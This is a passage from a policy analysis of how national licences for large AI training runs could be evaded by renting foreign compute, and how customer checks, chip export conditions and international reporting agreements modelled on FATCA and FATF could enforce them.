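The Chinese rentals are the closest thing to a real test, because the tenants were subject to two sets of home rules. There is no public evidence that training abroad exempted any of them from either set.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can also ask about the source and size of its training data and how the algorithm works. A company that trains a model in Malaysia and uses it in a public chatbot in mainland China therefore has to answer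 the same questions as one that trained in Hangzhou.

Alibaba and ByteDance both opened chatbots to the Chinese public under these rules in 2023. Two years later, the press reported that they were training models in Southeast Asia. They still served Chinese users, so the rules still applied to them.

The measures do not apply to companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China. A company can qualify for this exemption without training abroad, so a laboratory in Shanghai that sells only outside China is exempt whether it trains its models in Shanghai or in Johor.

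The data-export rules had a more visible effect. Chinese law allows some private data to leave the country, although press reports said it could not. Under provisions that China's internet regulator issued in March 2024, a company generally needs a security assessment before it exports "important data", the personal information of more than a million people, or the sensitive information of more than 10,000. Smaller transfers of personal information may need only a standard contract or certification, and some need neither.

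Sending the data to a foreign cluster triggers these rules, while training at home does not, so going abroad gave Chinese developers an extra legal duty. They reportedly responded by keeping any training on Chinese users' data at home. Carrying data out of the country can count as an export, just as uploading it can, so the four engineers who carried hard drives to Kuala Lumpur may have needed an assessment, depending on what was on the drives.

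The Chinese experience is good evidence that a rule triggered by entering the domestic market still applies when training moves abroad, and that data rules can restrict what developers move. It is weaker evidence on whether developers would obey a training licence, because China had not forbidden the training. Nobody has reported a Chinese firm training abroad to avoid registration, or being penalised for trying.

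### The argument that licences leak

Critics of a national licence could argue that it would only push training to other countries:

1. A developer can train on compute that is far from its own offices.
2. A licence binds only training on home soil.
3. Training will therefore move abroad.

The first premise is largely true, as the reported Chinese rentals suggest. It is weaker for the largest runs, because few foreign providers have enough spare chips. But a licence with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> would also cover many smaller runs that a foreign provider could host.

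The argument fails at the second premise, which is true only if legislators make the licence requirement depend on where training takes place. Governments often regulate what their own companies do abroad. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, for example, an American company that bribes a foreign official breaks American law even if the whole transaction takes place overseas. American law already takes the same approach to Americans who support certain foreign training runs for weapons or military intelligence.

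A market trigger also defeats the second premise. The European Union faced a similar problem with carbon emissions, because a steelmaker charged for its emissions in Germany might move production to a country that does not charge for them. The EU now charges importers for the emissions from certain goods, including steel, so a manufacturer gains less by moving if it still sells in Europe. The charge does not cover steel sold elsewhere, and a market-based AI licence would have the same gap.

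Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a developer also needs a reason to leave. Publishing a safety framework costs little compared with moving a large training run, so the lack of visible departures from California since January is weak evidence of what would happen under a strict licence.

Another version of the argument concerns foreign rivals. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, Roll Call reported. They are probably worried that developers in other countries would keep going. This is a serious objection to a national pause, but closing the offshore route to American companies would not answer it, because an American licence does not apply to a Chinese laboratory training in China.

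Some legislators would respond to both versions by limiting the compute available abroad. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would halt new American data centres and control exports of advanced chips to countries that lack comparable AI laws. The export controls would weaken the first premise, since a developer cannot rent chips that a foreign provider cannot get. But chips already abroad would remain available, and other exporters would in time have more reason to supply new ones.

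### One developer under three licences

Suppose a developer called Alder has its headquarters and staff in Country A. It wants to train a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and Country A requires a licence for training runs above 10<sup>26</sup>. A provider in Country B, which has no such law, offers to rent it 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 171 days and 62 million chip-hours. It would cost about $185 million at $3 an hour, or $444 million at the November market price of $7.19 for a slightly newer chip.

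If Country A requires a licence only for training on its own soil, a developer based there can rent a cluster in Country B, train the model without a licence and bring the weights home. Nothing in the law stops the developer from then selling the model in Country A.

Escaping the licence could be harder if the law counted training done abroad. Suppose Alder does three quarters of the training abroad and the rest, 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning, at home. If Country A counts only operations inside its borders, Alder stays under the threshold. If it counts all the training behind the model, as California and New York do, Alder would need a licence before starting the last stage at home. Alder could still avoid the licence by doing that stage in Country B too.

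If Country A licenses any developer based there, Alder needs permission before training in either country. It might set up a subsidiary in Country B to do the training, so the law has to cover companies that Alder controls. It might also pay an independent company to train a model to its specifications and then buy the weights. Wording like California's "initiated the training of" would help cover this case, but regulators would still have to decide whose project it was. Alder could also move its headquarters to Country B, but that is a different choice from renting chips there.

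If Country A licenses models on sale there, Alder can train in Country B without asking anyone. It needs permission only before it offers the finished model to customers in Country A. The regulator can then test the model itself, which is better than judging a plan, but it cannot prevent any harm that might arise during training or use inside the company. If the regulator refuses permission, Alder loses its home market but can still sell elsewhere.

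| What happens | Licence for training in A | Licence for developers based in A | Licence for models on sale in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder trains in B and sells in A | Not needed | Needed before training | Needed before sale |
| Alder trains in B and uses the model only inside the company | Not needed | Needed before training | Not needed |
| Alder trains in B and sells only outside A | Not needed | Needed before training | Not needed |
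| Alder trains in B and posts the weights online | Not needed | Needed before training | Depends on whether free release counts |
| A company based in B trains there and sells in A | Not needed | Not needed | Needed before sale |

The last row shows the main weakness of relying only on where the developer is based. Alder would need a licence, but a rival from Country B could sell the same kind of model to Alder's customers without one. Country A could require a licence both from developers based there and from anyone selling there. This would treat the two companies more equally and cover every case in the table that involves either Alder or sales in Country A.

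### Runs that the regulator never hears about

Enforcing a licence requirement for all developers based in Country A would still depend on someone finding out about an unlicensed run. The regulator would then have to prove only that Alder trained a model above the threshold without a licence, not where the run took place. It has little power over the foreign provider, but much of the evidence would be in Alder's own offices.

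Larger training runs are harder to hide. A payment of $185 million or more to a foreign cloud provider would probably appear in Alder's accounts, where an auditor or investor could ask about it. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be easier to hide because it would cost only $9 million to $22 million at the same prices. A lower threshold would therefore cover some runs that are harder to detect.

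Employees may be the best source of information about a secret training run. SB 53 extended whistleblower protections, according to Goodwin, but the final RAISE Act has none, according to MultiState. Cappelletti reported that a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposed superintelligence ban. Their support does not show that either would report a secret run, but a company planning one would have to trust everyone who worked on it.

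Alder would also have trouble using an illegal model openly. If it released a product that was clearly better than its licensed models, the regulator could ask how Alder had trained it and demand the records. A secret run is therefore worth more to a developer that intends to keep the model to itself.

### Models that stay inside the company

Market-based laws mostly don't cover models that a developer uses only internally. Under recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, a company that builds its own model into a product for sale has placed the model on the market. The recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are unaffected. A developer could therefore use a powerful model for its own research for some time before the market rules applied.

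The gap matters more as AI speeds up AI research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Reason reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. An unreleased model can evidently be valuable to the company that owns it, so a developer that trained one abroad could benefit without selling it.

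California partly addresses this problem by requiring a large developer's safety framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The developer must also publish a separate transparency report before or when it makes a new model available to someone else, so it does not have to publish one for a model it keeps internal.

The Sanders and Casar bill would prohibit both internal and external deployment of systems with the listed warning signs. A developer-based licence would also cover internal models if it applied before training rather than at release.

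### Weights released from abroad

Once a developer publishes its weights, anyone can download and run them, and no regulator can recall the copies. If Alder published its weights from Country B, a licensing law for developers based in Country A would still apply to it. The regulator could punish Alder but not undo the release, so such a law works here only if it deters the developer.

A market-based law can count a free release as putting a model on the market. The EU's AI Act does this, and exempts some open models from certain duties, but not the most powerful ones. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill, would treat an open release as deployment, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Even if a release breaks such a law, regulators may struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no local staff, assets or customers.

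Country A could also regulate local companies that use or host the weights. The Sanders and Casar bill would do this by banning possession of systems with certain traits, while New York leaves such companies out. Large cloud companies would probably obey a ban on hosting a particular model, but it would be very difficult to enforce one against everyone with a copy on a private computer.

The most likely source of such weights is a foreign developer that never needed Country A's licence. For example, Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and Americans can download them. Better rules on offshore training would not change that, because Moonshot is not an American company using a foreign cloud to avoid American law.

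### Would it be worth moving?

A developer deciding purely on money would train abroad if:

value of time saved + compliance costs saved > extra cost of foreign compute + (chance of getting caught × penalty)

Suppose Alder earns $10 billion a year and expects the new model to increase this by 10%. If a licence review delayed the model by three months, Alder would lose about $250 million in sales. Suppose also that foreign compute costs 20% more than compute at home, which adds about $89 million to a $444 million run. Before paperwork costs, Alder would gain about $161 million by moving the run abroad. These assumptions are only illustrative, and a smaller effect on sales could easily reverse the result.

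If the licence covers only training done in Country A, Alder could legally train abroad and probably would. If it covers all developers based in Country A, a fine could remove the gain from moving. The fine would have to exceed about $320 million if Alder had a 50% chance of getting caught, or about $1.6 billion if the chance were 10%.

Existing fines are mostly too small to deter evasion. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alder the maximum would be $300 million, slightly below the amount needed even at a 50% chance of detection. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Such fines may be enough to make a company publish a document, but not to deter one that stood to gain $161 million by breaking a licensing law.

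But moving might not save time. New Nvidia chips take six months or more to arrive, so a developer that had not already reserved foreign capacity could wait longer for chips than for a three-month licence review. A developer with its own data centres would also have to find other work for its expensive chips at home or leave them idle.

A long pause or a refusal would give a developer a much stronger reason to train abroad than a short review would, because the developer would have no lawful way to train the model at home. The incentive would be especially strong under the Sanders and Casar bill, because its pause would have no fixed end date and would begin at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a run of that size would be fairly cheap to move.

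The bill's penalties are severe enough to offset much of this. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. Reason objects that criminal liability would cover reckless violations, not only deliberate ones. That is a reasonable worry for a company unsure whether its model has a prohibited trait, but a company that rented a foreign cluster specifically to avoid the pause would struggle to claim that the violation was accidental. Its executives would risk prison if an engineer, an accountant or the foreign cloud provider reported them.

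## How could customer checks in other countries support a home licence?

A country can require a licence from every developer based there, wherever the developer trains its models, but the requirement can still fail if the regulator doesn't learn about a training run abroad. The foreign cloud provider knows who is renting its chips but usually has no duty to tell the customer's home government. Governments could put reporting duties on developers, on their own cloud companies abroad or on foreign buyers of advanced chips, or they could agree to share what their providers know. No country has a training licence yet, so none of these options has been tried for one. The closest precedent is in banking, where institutions in about a hundred countries report on their American customers.

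### The customer that nobody looks for

American rules on cloud customers mostly concern foreigners. Commerce's 2024 proposal left out American providers' foreign subsidiaries. It also left out American customers, unless the account gained a foreign owner or the customer resold compute to a foreigner, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The remote access rule does not cover American or European developers, so they can rent a large cluster in Japan without anyone having to report it to BIS.

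| Developer and provider | 2024 proposal | Remote access rule | Would the developer's home government learn of the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer, Japanese provider | No duty on the provider | No licence needed | No |
| American developer, Japanese subsidiary of an American provider | No duty on the provider | No licence needed | No |
| French developer, American provider | Identity check and possibly a training report | No licence needed | Only if Washington told Paris |
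| Chinese developer, Japanese provider | No duty on the provider | Licence needed for a large cluster | No; the application goes to Washington |

The gap exists because officials aimed the 2024 proposal mainly at hackers and the remote access rule mainly at China. A government that introduced a training licence could not rely on either measure to find its own companies' training runs abroad.

### A duty on developers to report their own runs

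Alder, the imaginary developer from the earlier example, is based in Country A, which licenses training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Alder wants to rent 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips in Country B. Country A could require Alder to report the location, provider, number of chips and expected size of any large run before it starts. This requirement would need approval only from Country A's legislature.

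The duty would work best if it began when Alder signed the rental contract. At peak speed, 15,000 B200s could pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 34 days, so a report due only after the run crossed the threshold would come too late to prevent anything.

The reporting duty relies on honesty, and a developer willing to train without a licence will probably skip the report too. But the duty would still make a secret run easier to punish, because the regulator would need to find only the contract, not prove how many operations the chips had done. The regulator could also compare declared runs with information from other sources. Egan and Heim suggested paying rewards to employees who report violations of customer-check rules, and Country A could offer the same to Alder's staff.

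### A duty on home-based cloud companies

Country A could also require cloud companies headquartered there to check customers and report large training runs in all their data centres, including those of foreign subsidiaries. The presidential order behind Commerce's 2024 proposal may have been too narrow to allow this, but a legislature could pass a broader law.

Such a law would be far more useful to the United States than to most countries. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, most of which belonged to American technology companies. The estimate dates from 2023 or earlier, and only a minority of the sites contained AI chips. France and Britain have few large cloud companies of their own, so the same law would uncover much less there.

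The host country would not have to sign an agreement, but its laws could interfere with the checks. If a Malaysian privacy or secrecy law barred a subsidiary there from giving customer records to a foreign government, the subsidiary could not comply with both countries' rules.

Alder could avoid the duty by choosing an independent local provider, if it found one with 15,000 recent chips available. The remote access rule may unintentionally strengthen this remedy, because American companies can get chips into the five listed countries more easily than their local competitors can, and will probably run a growing share of the new capacity there.

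### Conditions on chip exports

The United States could let foreign data centres get advanced chips only if they ask customers for proof of a home licence. Alder would give the provider its licence number, and the provider would check it with Country A's regulator before connecting the servers. A customer from a country without a licensing law would only have to prove where it was based.

BIS could copy the structure of the remote access rule. Suppliers would then need an export licence for chips they knew were going to a data centre serving unlicensed developers. BIS could also reward cooperation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have given approved data-centre companies a simpler process for receiving chips. The Carnegie researcher Tan noted in May that BIS already had the power to attach cloud conditions to chip exports but had historically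 not used it.

Only the American government formally has to agree to conditions on new chip shipments. Washington can therefore use them quickly, but other governments can't rely on them, since a British or French regulator would need the United States to enforce British or French licences. The conditions also have no effect on chips that providers already own, unless the provider wants to buy more.

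Hardware could reduce that last problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a 2025 proposal for chips that need continuous licensing, with tamper-resistant security modules and location checks. A government could in principle disable such a chip when its permission ran out. But the paper describes adoption as a bigger obstacle than engineering, and a host country might reasonably refuse to buy computers that a foreign government could switch off.

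### Agreements between governments

Country A and Country B could agree to share reports and recognise each other's licences. Country B would require its providers to report large rentals to its regulator, which would pass on to Country A any reports involving a company whose ultimate parent is there. Country B would also forbid providers to host such a company unless the company had a licence from Country A. In return, Alder would not need a second licence from Country B.

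Country B should recognise a licence only if it comes from the country where the developer is based. If it accepted a licence from any country in the agreement, developers would apply to the most lenient regulator. The two countries would also need matching thresholds. If Country A required licences for runs of at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but Country B's providers reported only those above 10<sup>26</sup>, Country A would not be told about the runs in between.

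Both governments, and probably both legislatures, would have to agree. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed that leading countries regulate at home first and later build an international regime with their allies. The regime could be a standards body, or a set of trade agreements covering AI products that meet safety standards. Any country that stays out and attracts the developers that members turn away would weaken it.

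The Megaspeed case shows how poorly governments can share information without a standing arrangement. Singapore's police had been investigating the company for about four months before they learned, on 24 June 2025, that the United States was also interested in it, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs. Singapore first asked American officials for help with the server maker Supermicro that July and repeated the request several times, but had still received little sixteen months later.

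The two governments were friendly and were investigating the same company. Routine reports on training runs might move faster, since they are less sensitive than a criminal investigation. Even so, an agreement would need named contacts and deadlines.

Malaysia acted much more quickly on a simpler request. The day after the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysian officials said they would advise every data-centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, as Tan reported in The Business Times. This was advice, not a legal ban, and Malaysia had a strong interest in keeping its access to American chips. But an operator can easily check customers against a list of names, and could check whether a developer has a licence about as easily.

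### How the United States gets reports from foreign banks

The US Congress faced a similar problem with tax. Americans owe tax on income from foreign accounts, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could not see most of those accounts. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to report accounts held by American taxpayers, or by foreign companies in which Americans have a substantial stake. Taxpayers must also declare large foreign assets themselves, so the IRS can compare the two reports.

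Banks had a strong reason to cooperate, because a bank that refused could lose 30% of certain payments from the United States, and few international banks could afford that. But some countries' laws prevented banks from reporting directly to a foreign government. Agreements between governments solved this, according to International Tax Review's *US updates FATCA list of intergovernmental agreements*. Under the more common type of agreement, banks report to their own tax authority, which sends the information to the IRS.

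The US Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act* page lists 113 jurisdictions with an agreement of some kind. Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all have one in force, and Indonesia has agreed to one in substance. BIS singled out the same five countries in November for the risk of chip diversion. Their governments have therefore accepted that local companies will report on American customers, at least when the penalty for refusing is high enough.

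Formal approval can be slow. The Treasury has treated Malaysia and Thailand as covered since 2014, but Malaysia's agreement came into force in 2022 and Thailand's in 2024.

The IRS found it easier to get reports from banks than to use them. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA, found in 2018 that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on FATCA but had taken little or no action on most of the activities it had planned. Many reports had missing or invalid taxpayer numbers, so the IRS could not match them to anyone. The Government Accountability Office described the same problem in *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019).

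The IRS's follow-up has been weak even when it knew whom to pursue. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS flagged FATCA noncompliance but followed up with few exams, penalties* reports that the agency identified 405 people with large foreign balances who appeared not to have complied. Bloomberg Government's *Watchdog Slams IRS Effort on Foreign-Asset Reporting Scofflaws* (2026) reports that officials referred 164 taxpayers for possible examination and examined only 12.

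A compute scheme could avoid the matching problem by giving each developer one number that all its subsidiaries must use. It would also have far fewer cases. A regulator that received 20 reports a year could investigate them all if it had the staff and wanted to.

### How international banking standards spread

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, takes a less one-sided approach. It publishes 40 recommendations on matters such as customer checks, and each country puts them into its own law. FATF (2025) describes them as the recognised global standard against money laundering and terrorist financing. Countries review each other's compliance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that FATF sometimes also monitors whether a government enforces its rules.

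The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can't force countries to comply, but it publishes a list of those with poor safeguards and calls on its members to check customers from them more closely. This makes business with the listed countries slower and more expensive. Governments can also share information through the Egmont Group, which connects 166 national financial intelligence units.

Heim and colleagues suggested the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a possible model for compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this model has the advantage of not needing a formal treaty. A similar body could write one set of customer checks for large rentals, review how countries applied them and list those that did not. Members could then restrict chip exports to the listed countries.

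FATCA is the better model for a single country's licence because it requires foreign companies to answer a narrow question about one country's people. But it depended on American financial power, which few governments could match. FATF's approach suits a group of countries with similar licences, and would be hard to start before any country has one.

### Where compute differs from banking

Compute should be easier to monitor than banking in some ways. Banks handle millions of customers, while only a limited number of buildings can house a cluster of 15,000 Blackwell chips, which needs about 22 megawatts. Nvidia also supplies most of the chips that matter, and no single supplier has that position in banking. Investigators can ask Nvidia for sales records, and it can cut off a buyer within weeks, as happened with Megaspeed.

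Other differences make monitoring harder:

- An international payment usually leaves records at two or more banks, but a training run may leave usage records at only one provider. If that provider lies, a regulator has no second bank to ask.
- Cloud providers have no tradition of reporting to governments, and no government has a unit with decades of experience in reading such reports.
- A developer can avoid providers altogether by buying its own chips and putting them in its own building abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies this as the main limit of the banking comparison.

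The last gap matters for a home licence because foreign customer checks apply only to rentals. Sales records could help, since the chip seller would know that Alder or one of its subsidiaries had bought thousands of chips.

### One run in two host countries

Suppose first that Country B has an agreement with Country A. Alder's run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 171 days and would proceed as follows:

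1. Alder orders 15,000 B200s. The provider identifies Alder's parent company and calculates that the cluster could pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.
2. The provider asks for Alder's licence number and confirms it with Country A's regulator.
3. The provider reports the rental to Country B's regulator, which forwards the report to Country A. Officials there compare it with Alder's own report.
4. The provider counts chip-hours during the run. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. At 40% utilisation, Alder would reach those levels on about days 43 and 69.
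5. After the run, Country A compares the total chip-hours with the amount of training that it licensed.

Without a licence, Alder would get no further than the second step, and Country A would learn that Alder had tried. Alder's best chance would be to order through a shell company in a third country. If the provider did not find out who controlled that company, it would not ask for Country A's licence or send Country A a report.

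Now suppose Country B refuses to take part and its law forbids providers from disclosing customer records. Country A would have to rely on Alder's accounts, Alder's employees and the chip seller for evidence. The seller's records might show that 15,000 B200s had gone to a data centre in Country B, but not who was using them.

If an employee reported the run on day 60, Country A could prosecute Alder's directors and order the company to stop the run, but it could not order the provider to switch off the chips. The United States would have more options than most countries. It could penalise Country B with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing, as the Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened to do to governments that tolerate evasion of the remote access rule.

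Those penalties would probably come too late to stop Alder. New chips take at least 26 weeks (182 days) to arrive, so even chips the provider ordered on the first day of the run would arrive after it ended. Cancelling the order would hurt the provider's next project and might deter other providers. In a country that refuses to cooperate, a licence therefore works mainly through the fear of punishment at home.

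### Sovereignty, secrecy and dependence on American chips

Host countries may object that another government is regulating companies on their territory. Tan, of Carnegie, expected customer checks on foreign data centres to reduce host countries' revenue and increase American authority over infrastructure on their soil. *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, raised a similar concern about the 2024 proposal, which would have let Commerce restrict cloud accounts for individuals or whole countries.

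Singapore shows how a host might cooperate without giving up control. It does not enforce American export controls, but by 24 November it was working with Washington on sharing information and on a mechanism for the United States to enforce them itself, according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026). Under a licensing agreement, the host could collect reports under its own law and decide which to forward. This largely answers the objection where the host has agreed, but it does not help with chip-export conditions, which the United States can impose without asking the host.

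Developers may object that reports would reveal their plans to a foreign government, perhaps one that supports a rival. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping reports short. The provider needs to know only whether a licence number is valid, and Country B's regulator needs only the customer's name, the dates and the chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggested that providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that can find the names two lists share without revealing the others. Regulators could use it too. Country B would still learn from even a short report that Alder was training something large.

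Relying on American control of chips creates a different problem, because American policy can change quickly. BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. A country whose licence depended on American export conditions could lose its main means of enforcement after an American election. The threat to withhold chips will also weaken if Chinese manufacturers learn to make good alternatives in large numbers.

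Egan and Heim saw that threat as a possible last resort and expected a scheme to work best with goodwill and a shared purpose. Reciprocity could provide some of both. If Country A also reported on Country B's developers, Country B would have a reason to keep to the agreement even once it could buy chips elsewhere.
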